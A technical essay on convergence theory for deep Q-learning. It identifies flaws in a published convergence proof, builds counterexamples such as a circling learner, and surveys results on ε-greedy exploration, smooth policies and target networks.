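Three steps of the argument don't hold as they stand in the April 2021 revision. These objections come from working through the argument, and nobody seems to have published a correction. Redder and colleagues also rely on the first two steps in their convergence proof.

The paper's Lemma 4 is false. It states that if μⁿ converges to μ^∞ in the time-averaged sense, then μⁿ(t) also converges to μ^∞(t) in distribution at almost every moment t. But μⁿ(t) is always a point mass, and point masses can only converge in distribution to another point mass. In the alternating example, μⁿ(t) sits entirely on A or entirely on B for every n, while μ^∞(t) is split evenly between them. If the lemma were true, the limiting equation would use only one state at each moment. With A alone, the weight would grow forever, and with B alone it would go to 0, but its actual limit is 1/3.

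The paper's proof of the lemma divides the possible failures into four cases, proves one and treats the others as identical. In the case it proves, the average of f under μⁿ(t) stays above its supposed limit by a fixed margin for all large n, which would contradict convergence of the time averages. But in the alternating example, the average keeps jumping from one side of the limit to the other, which is consistent with that convergence.

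The rest of the argument doesn't need the lemma. The equation for θ^∞ requires only that the integral of h(θ^∞(s), μⁿ(s)) over a window converge to the integral of h(θ^∞(s), μ^∞(s)). We can cut the window into intervals so short that θ^∞ hardly moves during any of them. Within each interval, h is almost a fixed continuous function of the state and action, so convergence of the time averages applies directly. We can make the remaining errors as small as we like. The same argument shows that μ^∞(t) is stationary for almost every t.

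To show that θ^∞ converges to an equilibrium, the proof changes the time variable to s = t/(1+t), which maps infinite time to s = 1. It then cites a theorem from Aubin and Cellina's textbook on differential inclusions. In the paper's paraphrase, if F is continuous and a solution of dx/dt = F(x) stays inside a closed set, then the solution converges to an equilibrium.

The theorem as paraphrased is false. For example, the equations dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x on a disc have only one equilibrium, the centre, but solutions starting anywhere else circle it forever without leaving the disc. The correct statement is that if a solution converges, its limit is an equilibrium. The change of variable also requires μ^∞(t) to vary continuously and to converge as t grows, but the proof shows only that limits exist along subsequences.

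A learner of this type can circle for ever, as a variant of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral does. The variant keeps their three-state ring with zero rewards, and predictions that define a point in a plane. The learner has two weights, which also define a point in a plane. The prediction point lies in the same direction from the centre as the weight point. Its distance from the centre increases smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weight point moves outwards, and stays at 1 once the weight point is at distance 1 or more.

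If the weights start outside that circle, the predictions don't depend on the length of the weight vector, so every update is at right angles to it. Its length can grow only through terms proportional to a(n)², which have a finite sum, so the weights stay bounded. But the TD target is always further round the ring, so the averaged update never vanishes and the weights never converge. At γ = 0.9, with weights at distance 1, the weight vector in the limiting equation turns by 0.13 radians per unit of algorithm time, or one full turn every 48 units.

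The proof uses the architecture only to show that the predictions are smooth in the weights and stay bounded when the weights do. The circling learner has both properties along its path, although it isn't a standard network with squashing activations. An argument that relied only on these properties would prove that the circling learner converges, which it doesn't.

In *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Avrachenkov, Borkar and colleagues raise a related objection to the algorithm. They see no reason why a semi-gradient equation should converge, even when the data come from a fixed policy. The convergence proof for linear TD learning doesn't carry over, because the max over actions breaks the averaging step it relies on. In March 2021 they knew of no convergence proof for Q-learning with neural networks.

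A zero of the averaged semi-gradient is generally not a minimum of the average squared Bellman loss, because the semi-gradient isn't the gradient of that loss. The paper nevertheless describes θ̄ as a local minimiser of the loss. In the alternating example, the average squared Bellman error is (1 + 2.25θ²)/2, which has its minimum of 0.5 at θ = 0. The learner goes to θ = 1/3, where the error is 0.625.

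In this example, the learner's answer, θ = 1/3, is better than the minimum of the loss, θ = 0. At θ = 0 both predictions are 0, while at θ = 1/3 the prediction for B is exactly right and the prediction for A is closer to its true value. Missing the minimum is therefore not a fault in the algorithm, but it does mean that the theorem can't guarantee a low Bellman loss.

### What survives

After the repair, A1 to A5 imply that the weights track the driven equation over every finite window. They also imply that any limit of the restarted trajectories solves dθ/dt = h(θ, μ^∞(t)), where, for almost every t, μ^∞(t) is stationary for the state process.

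If the weights converge to some θ̄, the theorem's condition is easy to derive. The limiting trajectory θ^∞ is then constant, so its rate of change is zero, and h(θ̄, μ^∞(t)) = 0 for almost every t. Averaging μ^∞(t) over one unit of time gives a single distribution μ̄, which is stationary and satisfies h(θ̄, μ̄) = 0 because averaging preserves both properties. This argument needs neither Lemma 4 nor the change of time variable.

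Even without convergence, the updates average out to zero over a long run, because the weights stay bounded and so their total displacement divided by the elapsed algorithm time goes to zero. For a learner that circles, this average covers the whole loop, and the averaged update at any single point on the loop can be far from zero.

One can describe this situation with an occupation measure over the weights instead of the data, which records how much algorithm time the learner spends in each part of weight space. Katselis studies such measures when the limiting equation has an equilibrium that attracts every trajectory exponentially fast. The measure then shrinks to a point mass at the equilibrium. With steps of 1/n^0.8, the expected root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium over the run falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/n^0.1 when algorithm time weights the updates, and as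 1/n^0.4 when every update counts equally. Algorithm time gives the large early steps more weight, so their effect on the average fades more slowly. Deep Q-learning is not guaranteed to have such an equilibrium, and for the circling learner the measure spreads around the whole circle.

### A stronger claim with stronger assumptions

In the ICML paper *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks*, Qi (2025) makes the much stronger claim that the predictions of a deep Q-network converge to Q⋆ itself. The setting is a control problem with a finite time horizon, in which the state moves continuously in response to the agent's actions and random shocks. The networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds a small correction to the previous layer's output.

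One theorem shows that if Q⋆ is continuous, then for any ε some such network is within ε of Q⋆ on a bounded region, and the state stays in that region with probability as close to one as we like. The theorem doesn't show that training finds this network.

The convergence theorem applies standard results on stochastic approximation to the semi-gradient update. Besides the usual conditions on the step sizes, it assumes that

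- the data come from a fixed process with a single long-run distribution
- the weights stay in a fixed bounded set and the targets are bounded
- some weights in the set represent Q⋆ exactly, and the averaged update is zero only where the predictions equal Q⋆
- the errors and the updates satisfy a "negative correlation condition"

The negative correlation condition requires a constant c > 0 such that, at every θ,

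average of (Q − Q⋆) δ ‖∇Q‖² ≤ −c × average of (Q − Q⋆)² ‖∇Q‖²

Here δ is the Bellman error averaged over next states, and the outer averages are over the data. Roughly, the condition requires that when a prediction is too high, its update pushes it down on average. Qi acknowledges that the condition is strong and that checking it for deep networks is an open problem. Exact representation is also a strong assumption, since the existence theorem provides only an approximation.

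The negative correlation condition also doesn't imply convergence. It contains only ‖∇Q‖², which measures how each update affects its own prediction, and leaves out the rest of the tangent kernel, which measures how the update affects other states. Qi derives an expression for how fast the total error changes, which involves every pair of states, and notes that linking it to the condition would take further steps. The proof then obtains stability only "if we accept" that the condition is enough.

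The circling learner shows that the negative correlation condition doesn't guarantee stability. Its correct predictions are all zero, which correspond to zero weights, and the averaged update vanishes nowhere else. Its data come from a fixed process with a single long-run distribution. It satisfies the condition at every θ where the condition applies, with c = 1 − γ/4, or 0.775 at γ = 0.9. The Bellman error has one part that points towards the centre and another that points round the circle. The second part cancels in the condition's average over the three states, but it doesn't cancel in the o.d.e., where it keeps the weights turning for ever. The ring has only three states, whereas Qi's states vary continuously, but the step from the condition to stability doesn't depend on that difference.

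| | Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier | Qi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | From the learner's own changing policy, with several possible stationary distributions | From a fixed process with one long-run distribution |
| Weights | Bounded by assumption | In a fixed bounded set by assumption |
| Network | Smooth activations, any size | Able to represent Q⋆ exactly |
| Stated conclusion | The weights converge to a zero of the averaged semi-gradient | The predictions converge to Q⋆ |
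| What the argument supports | If the weights converge, their limit is such a zero | If the limiting equation leads to Q⋆ from every start, so does the algorithm |

Qi's experiments don't test the convergence theorem, which assumes a fixed data process. The agents' exploration probability falls from 1 towards 0.01 during training, so their data come from a policy that changes with the weights. The agents also use a target network and a replay buffer. The experiments compare five configurations on a one-dimensional task, with one random seed and 300 episodes each.

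## What happens when the policy gathering the data changes with the weights?

When a tiny change in the weights changes the greedy action, the agent's data change abruptly and the averaged update h(θ) jumps. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier's driven equation avoids the jump, but their theorem gives little information about which limits are possible. Analysing the jump gives more, though mostly for learners with linear features.

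### One weight, two equilibria

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Action 1 earns −4, action 2 earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking action 2 forever is worth 10, and taking action 1 once before switching to action 2 is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The learner has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for action 1 and 2θ for action 2, so both predictions are exactly right at θ = 5. It explores ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, so the action with the lower prediction gets 5 per cent of the updates.

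If θ is positive, action 2 looks better, and if θ is negative, action 1 does. Averaging the updates in each case gives

- dθ/dt = 1.7 − 0.34θ for θ > 0
- dθ/dt = −3.7 − 0.205θ for θ < 0

The rate of change of θ jumps from −3.7 to 1.7 as θ passes 0, so θ goes to 5 if it starts above 0 and to about −18 if it starts below. At −18 the agent takes action 1 nearly all the time and gets a reward of −4 per step. Both equilibria are stable, even though the features can represent Q⋆ exactly and the agent keeps trying both actions.

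With more weights, the weight space splits into regions, one for each greedy policy that the features can express. Each region is a cone, because doubling every weight doubles every prediction and keeps their order. Within a region the agent's policy is fixed, so the data have one long-run distribution and the equation is linear, usually with one equilibrium. That equilibrium may lie outside the region, and then the weights leave the region before reaching it. If two neighbouring regions each have their equilibrium on the other's side of the boundary, the weights may be unable to settle in either region.

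### Sticking at a boundary

*Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a one-line equation in which dθ/dt is −1 when θ is above 0 and +1 otherwise. From any starting point the weight θ reaches 0, and the solution can't continue from there. The weight can't stay at 0, because its rate of change there is +1, and it can't leave, because the rate on either side would push it back. A learning algorithm with shrinking steps still converges to 0, moving back and forth across it.

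A differential inclusion deals with this by allowing a set of rates at each point. Inside a region, the set contains only h(θ). On a boundary, it contains every weighted average of the updates in the regions that meet there, which in this example is every rate from −1 to +1. This includes zero, so θ = 0 is an equilibrium. Each update's weight in the average is the share of algorithm time that the learner spends on that side of the boundary.

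*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) uses a small problem to show how a learner ends up in this position. Each episode starts in state A. Going left leads through B and then D, for a total reward of 0, and going right leads through C and then E, for a total of 2. The learner uses one weight, u, for both B and E, and another, w, for both C and D. At A it goes right if w is larger than u.

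In one version of the problem the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. Suppose the learner moves each prediction towards the reward that actually followed. While the agent goes left, u moves towards 0 and w towards 1. While it goes right, u moves towards 3 and w towards 2. Up to a constant factor, the gap g = w − u therefore follows

- dg/dt = −1 − g for g > 0, when the agent goes right
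- dg/dt = 1 − g for g < 0, when the agent goes left

Near g = 0, this is the one-line example. The greedy choice keeps flipping, the agent spends half its episodes on each path, and both weights settle at 1.5. The agent earns 1 per episode on average, although it could earn 2.

Young and Sutton get two other outcomes by changing only the order in which the rewards arrive:

| True values of B, D, C, E | Predictions u, w after learning on the left path | Predictions u, w after learning on the right path | Outcome |
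| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 (right looks better) | 3, 2 (left looks better) | The choice flips forever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0, −1 (left looks better) | −1, 2 (right looks better) | The agent keeps the path it is on |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0, −1 (left looks better) | 3, 2 (left looks better) | The agent always ends up on the left |

In every case the learner can predict the values on its current path exactly. But its choice at A also depends on a state off that path, and it predicts that state's value from whichever state shares its weight. Young and Sutton ran ε-greedy Q-learning 30 times on each version and saw the same three behaviours.

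### Which limits are possible with linear features

Gopalan and Thoppe proved a general theorem for Q-learning and for SARSA, a variant whose target uses the action the agent's policy picks next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, the predictions are linear in the weights, and the policy is ε-greedy. The algorithm includes an idealised replay buffer and target network. Each sample is a fresh draw from the long-run distribution of one of the last few policies, which removes Markov noise, and the target network's step sizes are so much larger than the learner's that the two sets of weights become identical in the limit.

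According to the theorem, if the weights stay bounded, they converge with probability one to an internally chain transitive set of the differential inclusion. This is Benaim's result with the inclusion in place of the differential equation. The buffer length, copying rate and step-size schedule don't appear in the inclusion, so tuning them can change how often a run reaches a bad limit but can't remove the limit.

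Gopalan and Thoppe show that ε-greedy Q-learning with a table converges to Q⋆, because the largest error in the table falls along every solution of the inclusion, including solutions that run along a boundary. In the tabular case, the equilibrium of each region's equation is the true Q-function of that region's policy, which lies inside the region only if the policy is already optimal. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) similarly describes tabular learning from complete returns as a linear system that switches whenever the greedy policy does.

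This protection disappears with shared features. Gopalan and Thoppe's main example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and two weights, and the weights (1, 0) represent Q⋆ exactly. The table gives the equilibrium of each region's equation and the value of each greedy policy without exploration, both calculated from the published transition probabilities and rewards.

| Action in state 1, state 2 | Worth from state 1, state 2 | Equilibrium | Where the equilibrium lies |
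| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1 (optimal) | 2.58, 1.91 | (1, 0) | In its own region |
| 2, 2 | 0.39, −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | In its own region |
| 1, 1 | −1.34, −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | In the region of 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | −2.38, −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | In the region of 1, 1 |

The learner has three stable outcomes. It can find the optimal policy. It can settle on the policy 2, 2, although the neighbouring region belongs to the optimal policy. Or it can get stuck on the boundary between the last two regions, near (−1.07, 0.20), where it flips between the two worst policies and spends about nine tenths of algorithm time on the worse one. Gopalan and Thoppe ran the algorithm three times from the same weights, chosen to make the initial greedy policy optimal, and got each outcome once.

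Another of their examples, with γ = 0.75, has only one limit, which corresponds to the worst of the four policies. That policy has values of −4.36 and −1.86 from the two states, while the best policy, which the features can also express, has values of −0.34 and 0.72.

### Exploring with a fixed policy

If the agent explores with a policy that never changes, h no longer jumps, because the max alone causes only kinks. Most convergence theory for Q-learning with function approximation, including that of Zap Q-learning, assumes such a policy. But the data then come from a different policy than the greedy one whose value the max computes, so the learner faces the off-policy problem that can make linear TD learning diverge.

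In the one-weight example, suppose the agent picks its action by flipping a fair coin. For positive θ the equation becomes dθ/dt = 0.2θ − 1. The correct weight, 5, is still an equilibrium, but it is now unstable. A weight that starts above 5 grows without limit, and one that starts below 5 goes to −0.87, where action 1 looks better.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, work out every case for a learner with one weight and non-negative features. They compare the average squared feature with γ times the average product of the current feature and the largest feature available in the next state. If the first quantity is larger, there is a single equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it. Otherwise, there are either no equilibria or two, and with two the weight diverges if it starts beyond the unstable one. In the coin-toss example, the first quantity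 is smaller, at 2.5 against 2.7. If both actions in that example earned 1, there would be no equilibrium and the weight would always diverge.

Learning with fixed exploration can also converge to a bad policy. In the first version of Young and Sutton's problem, suppose the agent chooses its path at A by tossing a coin and learns from one-step targets. The predictions converge to 4/3 for B and E and 2/3 for C and D. The learner's preference stops switching between paths, but it settles on the left path, which earns 0.

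Two 2026 papers give positive results for fixed exploration. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions on the features and the sampling distribution under which a slowly changing target makes linear Q-learning converge exactly. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) treats agents that can't tell some states apart, so that each group of such states shares one row of the Q-table. Its algorithm, Committed Q-learning, picks an action when the agent enters a group and keeps to it until the agent leaves. The row then holds the action's value from the states where the agent enters, which is what the agent needs to decide whether to enter.

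The table converges with probability one if the fixed policy tries every action in every group, every episode eventually ends, and the step sizes shrink like 1/n. The proof uses Liu, Chen and Zhang's extension of the Borkar-Meyn theorem. If the environment is "rewire-robust", the resulting policy is the best one that depends only on the current group. Roughly, rewire-robust means that redirecting the agent's entries among a group's existing entrance states wouldn't change which policy is best. In simulated corridors, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even when the corridor was very short, while the committed version quickly found the best policy. These runs used ε-greedy exploration with a shrinking ε, which the theorem doesn't cover. The change would not help in Young and Sutton's problem, where the agent leaves each group after one step.

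### Smoothing the policy

Another response is to make the policy depend smoothly on the weights. A softmax policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(κQ), where κ controls how greedy it is. In the first version of Young and Sutton's problem, a softmax choice at A removes the flipping. The equation for the gap becomes dg/dt = 1 − 2p − g, where p is the probability of going right. Its single equilibrium is at g = 0 and p = ½, where the agent still earns 1 on average. As Young and Sutton point out, a smooth policy guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't remove the bad outcomes in the other two versions.

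*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) studies SARSA with linear features and policies that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the action probabilities change by at most C per unit change in the weights. Gopalan and Thoppe note that such analyses need C to be small, so they reveal little about ε-greedy learners. To approach Q⋆, the agent must also become greedier over time, which increases C. For a softmax mixed with random exploration, *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a constant of (1 − ε)κ, which goes to infinity as the policy approaches ε-greedy.

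*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) and a 2024 sequel analyse the "tamed Gibbs policy", a nearly greedy policy designed to keep the weights bounded. With probability ε it picks a random action, and otherwise it uses a softmax whose inverse temperature κ is divided by roughly the length of the weight vector θ. When θ is long, the policy depends almost entirely on the direction of θ, so growth in the weights doesn't make the policy any sharper.

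The result applies to Q-learning with linear features, for a small enough ε and a large enough κ. With probability one, the weights end up within a bound that doesn't depend on where they started. The projected Bellman equation, which is the condition h(θ) = 0 for linear features, also has at least one solution. The on-policy argument for linear TD learning carries over because data that come almost entirely from the greedy policy match the policy that the max evaluates, so the averaged update pulls long weight vectors inwards. In the one-weight example, the weight stays bounded with ε-greedy data but not with coin-toss data.

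This guarantee doesn't cover convergence. Mehta and Meyn prove that a learner with one weight converges to one of finitely many equilibria. With two weights, the theory doesn't rule out cycles, and with more weights it doesn't rule out more complicated behaviour.

Even when the weights converge, they may converge to a bad limit. Mehta and Meyn built a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs. One feature is the true Q-function and the other is the Q-function for a different set of costs. With κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, there are two stable equilibria, the correct one at (1, 0) and another at about (0.008, 0.994). The greedy policy at the incorrect equilibrium has an expected cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the best policy. About half of 500 runs went to each equilibrium, from a starting point chosen to give an even split.

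In this problem, purely random exploration leads to the correct weights from every starting point. Mehta and Meyn have no theory that explains why it does better here. They suggest training several times and keeping the best policy.

### How much of this applies to neural networks

For a network, h jumps for the same reason, because a small change in the weights can flip a greedy choice. But the regions are no longer cones, and the equation inside each one is nonlinear, so its solutions can circle or diverge even within a single region. Gopalan and Thoppe's theorem and Meyn's guarantee both assume linear features.

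The evidence that networks suffer from the same problems is experimental. Young and Sutton replaced their shared weights with a one-hidden-layer network that received each state as a position on a line. With two hidden units, the network could fit the values along either path but not both. Four units were enough for good performance on all three versions of the problem, although learning was slow on the third.

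With two units, the agent kept flipping on the first version. On the second, many runs approached the inferior policy at first, but all 30 eventually found the better one. On the third, 7 of 30 runs ended up flipping and the rest settled on predictions that favoured the inferior path. The difference between two and four units suggests that these failures come from too little capacity, which Young and Sutton expect to be usual for agents in worlds much larger than their networks.

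Gopalan and Thoppe trained deep Q-networks on randomly generated problems with ten states and ten actions. More than half of the runs ended with a greedy policy worse than the untrained network's, and about a fifth ended with a much worse one. Every run had the same fixed training budget, so it is unclear whether these runs had converged to a bad limit or needed more training.

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the one positive theorem for networks under ε-greedy exploration. It proves that an iterative version of deep Q-learning with a target network, replay and a decaying ε converges to Q⋆. A larger ε widens the region from which the algorithm converges but slows convergence. The guarantee is therefore local and does not rule out other, worse limits outside that region.

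## What does a target network do to the trajectory?

With a target network, the averaged update depends on both the learner's weights θ and the copy θ′:

h(θ, θ′) = average of [r + γ max Q(x′, ·; θ′) − Q(x, a; θ)] ∇Q(x, a; θ)

When the two sets are equal, this is the ordinary averaged update h(θ). Deep Q-learning's copy every C steps is called a hard update. Many other learners make a soft update, which moves θ′ part of the way towards θ at every step:

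θ′(n+1) = θ′(n) + b(n) [θ(n+1) − θ′(n)]

The effect of a target network on the limiting equation depends on how fast its weights θ′ move compared with θ. If θ is copied to θ′ every C updates, with C fixed, and the learner's steps a(n) shrink to zero, then the algorithm time between copies, about C a(n), also goes to zero. In the limit the target does not lag, and the weights follow dθ/dt = h(θ), as they would without a target network. This supports Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier's remark that a target network does not alter convergence, since they assume shrinking steps.

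If b(n)/a(n) instead approaches a constant ρ, the target still lags behind the learner, and the learner's weights θ and the target's weights θ′ follow the coupled equations dθ/dt = h(θ, θ′) and dθ′/dt = ρ(θ − θ′). If b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, the target moves so slowly that the learner always has time to adjust to it. Vivek Borkar's two-time-scale theorem of 1997 covers this case.

### The two-time-scale theorem

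The theorem is about any pair of coupled updates, one fast and one slow:

- θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) [h(θ(n), w(n)) + noise]
- w(n+1) = w(n) + b(n) [g(θ(n), w(n)) + noise]

Both step-size sequences satisfy the usual conditions, and b(n)/a(n) goes to zero. For every frozen value of the slow weights w, the fast equation dθ/dt = h(θ, w) must have a single equilibrium F(w) that attracts every trajectory, and F must not change too abruptly with w. The slow equation

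dw/dt = g(F(w), w)

must also have a single equilibrium w⋆ that attracts every trajectory. If the weights stay bounded, then with probability one w converges to w⋆ and θ converges to F(w⋆).

The proof uses a separate clock for each update. The fast clock adds up the a(n), and the slow clock adds up the b(n). On the fast clock, the slow weights move at a speed proportional to b(n)/a(n), which shrinks toward zero, so they become nearly constant. On the slow clock, the fast weights have more and more time to settle. For example, if a(n) = 1/n^0.6 and b(n) = 1/n, the fast clock advances by about 8 units while the slow clock advances by one unit from update 100, and by about 309 units when the slow clock does so from update one million.

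Borkar assumed independent noise and bounded weights. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar removed the assumption of bounded weights, but still required independent noise. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights stay bounded and converge under Markov noise, without projection, even when the data can take arbitrarily large values.

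Their proof rescales both sets of weights as Borkar and Meyn did and requires both rescaled equations to be stable. The main new step bounds the length of the fast weights by K(1 + M), where K depends on the run and M is the greatest length the slow weights have had so far. Earlier proofs bounded the fast weights in terms of the current slow ones, but that stronger bound is not available under these noise conditions.

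### The target follows an equation of its own

For a target network, w is θ′ and g is θ − θ′. While the target is frozen, the fast equation is gradient descent on a real loss. It leads to F(θ′), the weights that best fit the targets computed from θ′. The slow equation is therefore

dθ′/dt = F(θ′) − θ′

The target network's parameters θ′ stop changing where F(θ′) = θ′. At these points h(θ′, θ′) = 0, so they are exactly the equilibria of the learner without a target network.

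Their stability can change, and linear features show how. Let G = ΦᵀDΦ, the average product of each pair of features over the training data. If the data come from a fixed distribution, then

F(θ′) − θ′ = G⁻¹ h(θ′)

A slow target network thus multiplies the averaged update by G⁻¹. Because this matrix is invertible, the equilibria stay the same, but the update's direction can change. With a single weight, G is a positive number, so the target network can change only how fast the weight moves.

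An example with two weights shows a target network preventing divergence. Let γ = 0.9 and let all rewards be zero. State A has the prediction θ₁ and always leads to C, whose prediction is 2(θ₁ + θ₂). State B has the prediction θ₂ and always leads to D, whose prediction is −2(θ₁ + θ₂). Episodes end after C and D. The learner updates only A and B, and A gets nine updates in ten. Without a target network,

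- dθ₁/dt = 0.9 × (0.8θ₁ + 1.8θ₂)
- dθ₂/dt = 0.1 × (−1.8θ₁ − 2.8θ₂)

Without a target network, the weights spiral outwards and double in size about every 3.2 units of algorithm time. An increase in θ₁ raises its own target, and θ₂ should counteract this, but θ₂ gets only a ninth as many updates. With a slow target network, the learner fits both A and B fully before the targets move, so the factors 0.9 and 0.1 disappear from the equations and both weights go to zero.

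The target doesn't have to be infinitely slow. In the coupled equations, this learner converges when the target moves at less than about a sixth of the learner's pace (ρ below about 0.17). Under hard updates, at least 5.8 units of algorithm time must pass between copies, which is 5,800 updates at a constant step size of 0.001.

### The two-state example and the ridge penalty

A target network does not help the two-state example, in which a state with feature 1 always leads to a state with feature 2 and the learner updates only the first. For a frozen θ′, the fast equation is dθ/dt = 2γθ′ − θ, which settles at 2γθ′. The slow equation is then

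dθ′/dt = (2γ − 1)θ′

This is the same equation as before, on a slower clock, and it still diverges for γ above ½.

A ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero with strength η, can stop the divergence. The fast equation becomes dθ/dt = 2γθ′ − (1 + η)θ, and the slow one becomes

dθ′/dt = [2γ/(1 + η) − 1] θ′

The penalised learner is stable only when η exceeds 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The target network does not help stability here either, because the same penalty stabilises a learner without one under the same condition.

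The penalty also moves the equilibrium, so a stable learner can still predict badly. As an extreme example, suppose leaving the first state earns −0.98 and the second state has a true value of 2. With γ = 0.99, the correct weight is 1, but the learner settles at −49 when η = 1 and at −0.96 when η = 2. Every penalty strong enough to stabilise the learner makes the equilibrium weight negative, so the learner's predictions are worse than if it always predicted zero.

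*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) gives convergent algorithms for the deadly triad, including linear Q-learning, by adding a ridge penalty and projections to a target network. Lee points out that these algorithms converge to the equilibrium of the penalised problem, which generally differs from that of the original problem.

### Where the theorem does not reach

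The two-time-scale theorem is mostly a heuristic for neural networks, which can violate its assumptions. Regression on a frozen target can have many local minima, so the fast equation need not have a single equilibrium. The rescaled update also has no finite limit in a deep network, for the same reason that the Borkar-Meyn theorem fails there.

The circling learner, whose predictions go round the three-state ring forever, shows that this can matter. A frozen target lies 60 degrees ahead of the predictions that produced it. The learner's weights turn until they point at the target, but they can't shrink, because beyond distance 1 from the centre their length has no effect on the predictions. The copy then moves towards the weights, which moves the target ahead again.

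In the slow limit, the target network settles into a circle at half the learner's distance from the centre, 60 degrees behind the learner, and completes a lap every 3.6 units of its own algorithm time. The theorem doesn't apply here because the fast equation has a whole line of equilibria.

### Copying periods in linear Q-learning

Practical learners use constant step sizes. Lee analyses these for linear Q-learning without noise, with data from a fixed distribution that includes every state-action pair.

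The analysis tracks the error, θ − θ⋆, from one copy to the next. The difference between two maxima over actions is always a weighted average of the differences for the individual actions. Each copying period therefore multiplies the error by a matrix that belongs to some policy, or by an average of such matrices. For a policy π, a period of m updates and a constant step size a, the matrix is

F_π + (I − aG)ᵐ (I − F_π)

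Here F_π is the matrix for a learner that fits its targets completely before each copy. If the step size is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G, the learner would settle under a frozen target, and the second term vanishes as m grows. The learner therefore behaves much like ordinary Q-learning when the target is copied often, and much like a series of complete fits when it is copied rarely.

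The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the fastest long-run growth rate, per multiplication, that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially regardless of the order of the policies. Lee's main theorem shows that if the radius for complete fits is below 1, learning converges for all sufficiently long periods, and if it is above 1, all sufficiently long periods fail this test. The radius for ordinary Q-learning determines the result for the shortest period in the same way. An intermediate period can fail the test even when the shortest and all sufficiently long periods pass, or pass when they fail.

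Three small examples with one action per state cover three of the four combinations. The table gives the factor by which the error changes between copies, with γ = 0.9 and a = 0.1. The first two columns are for the two-state example, where the second state's feature is 2 in the first column and −2 in the second. The last column is for the example with states A to D.

| Updates between copies | Second feature 2 | Second feature −2 | States A to D |
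| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The first learner diverges for every period, although a longer period slows the growth per update. The second converges without a target network but diverges once the period reaches 12 updates, because each complete fit overshoots zero by a factor of 1.8. The third diverges for periods up to 57 and converges for longer ones. These learners never train on some states, which violates Lee's assumptions, but updating those states very rarely would barely change the numbers.

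Soft updates give similar results. If the radius for complete fits is below 1, the learner converges for every sufficiently small rate b. If ordinary Q-learning passes the test, the learner also converges for b close to 1, provided that the target moves towards the newly updated θ. If the target moves towards the previous θ, it lags one step behind even at b = 1, and the guarantee for ordinary Q-learning no longer carries over. The condition for small b is sufficient but not necessary. The learner with the feature of −2 fails it but still converges with a slow soft update, because its slow equation is dθ′/dt = −2.8θ′.

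In all these cases the limit is the equilibrium of the original problem, with no penalty or projection to shift it. However, the test is conservative, because a radius above 1 only means that some sequence of policies would make the error grow, and a real run may never produce that sequence. The test is also hard to apply, because there is one matrix for every deterministic policy, or ten billion matrices with ten states and ten actions.

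A tabular learner still converges with a target network, but more slowly. If it updates every entry at every step with step size a, each period of m updates between copies multiplies the error by γ + (1−γ)(1−a)ᵐ, which is always below 1. A larger m shrinks the error more per period, but each period takes more updates. With γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1, ordinary Q-learning halves its error in about 700 updates, while a learner that copies every 100 updates needs about 6,900.

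### Averaging over copying periods

The right period depends on the problem. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) averages over all periods instead of choosing one. The next target is an average of the weights that training against the frozen target would give after 1, 2, 3 or more updates, with the result after m updates receiving a share (1−λ)λᵐ⁻¹. The average period is 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0 is ordinary Q-learning and λ close to 1 approaches a complete fit to the frozen target.

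Nobody has to run infinitely many updates to compute this average, because the series has a closed form:

θ′ ← θ′ + a [(1−λ)I + λaG]⁻¹ h(θ′)

At λ = 0 this is a plain step along h, and at λ = 1 it is a full step along G⁻¹h, the direction that a slow target network follows. The matrix in brackets is invertible for every λ between 0 and 1, so the equilibria are again unchanged. As in the theorem for fixed periods, the learner behaves like ordinary Q-learning when λ is small and as it does with complete fits when λ is near 1. In the example with states A to D, the learner converges once λ exceeds about 0.98, which corresponds to an average period of about 51 updates.

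The closed form requires solving a linear system with one unknown per feature. Lee also gives a version that takes less computation, in which an auxiliary vector tracks that solution while the target moves slowly. This version converges if the exact one does and the target's step size is small enough. A third version draws a random period for each copy, and its guarantee requires the matrices for all policies and periods together to have a joint spectral radius below 1.

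### Training the target by gradient descent

Lee and colleagues replace the copy with a second learner. In their asymmetric method, θ follows the usual update and the target network learns to predict the output of the first network:

θ′ ← θ′ + aβ [Q(x, a; θ) − Q(x, a; θ′)] ∇Q(x, a; θ′)

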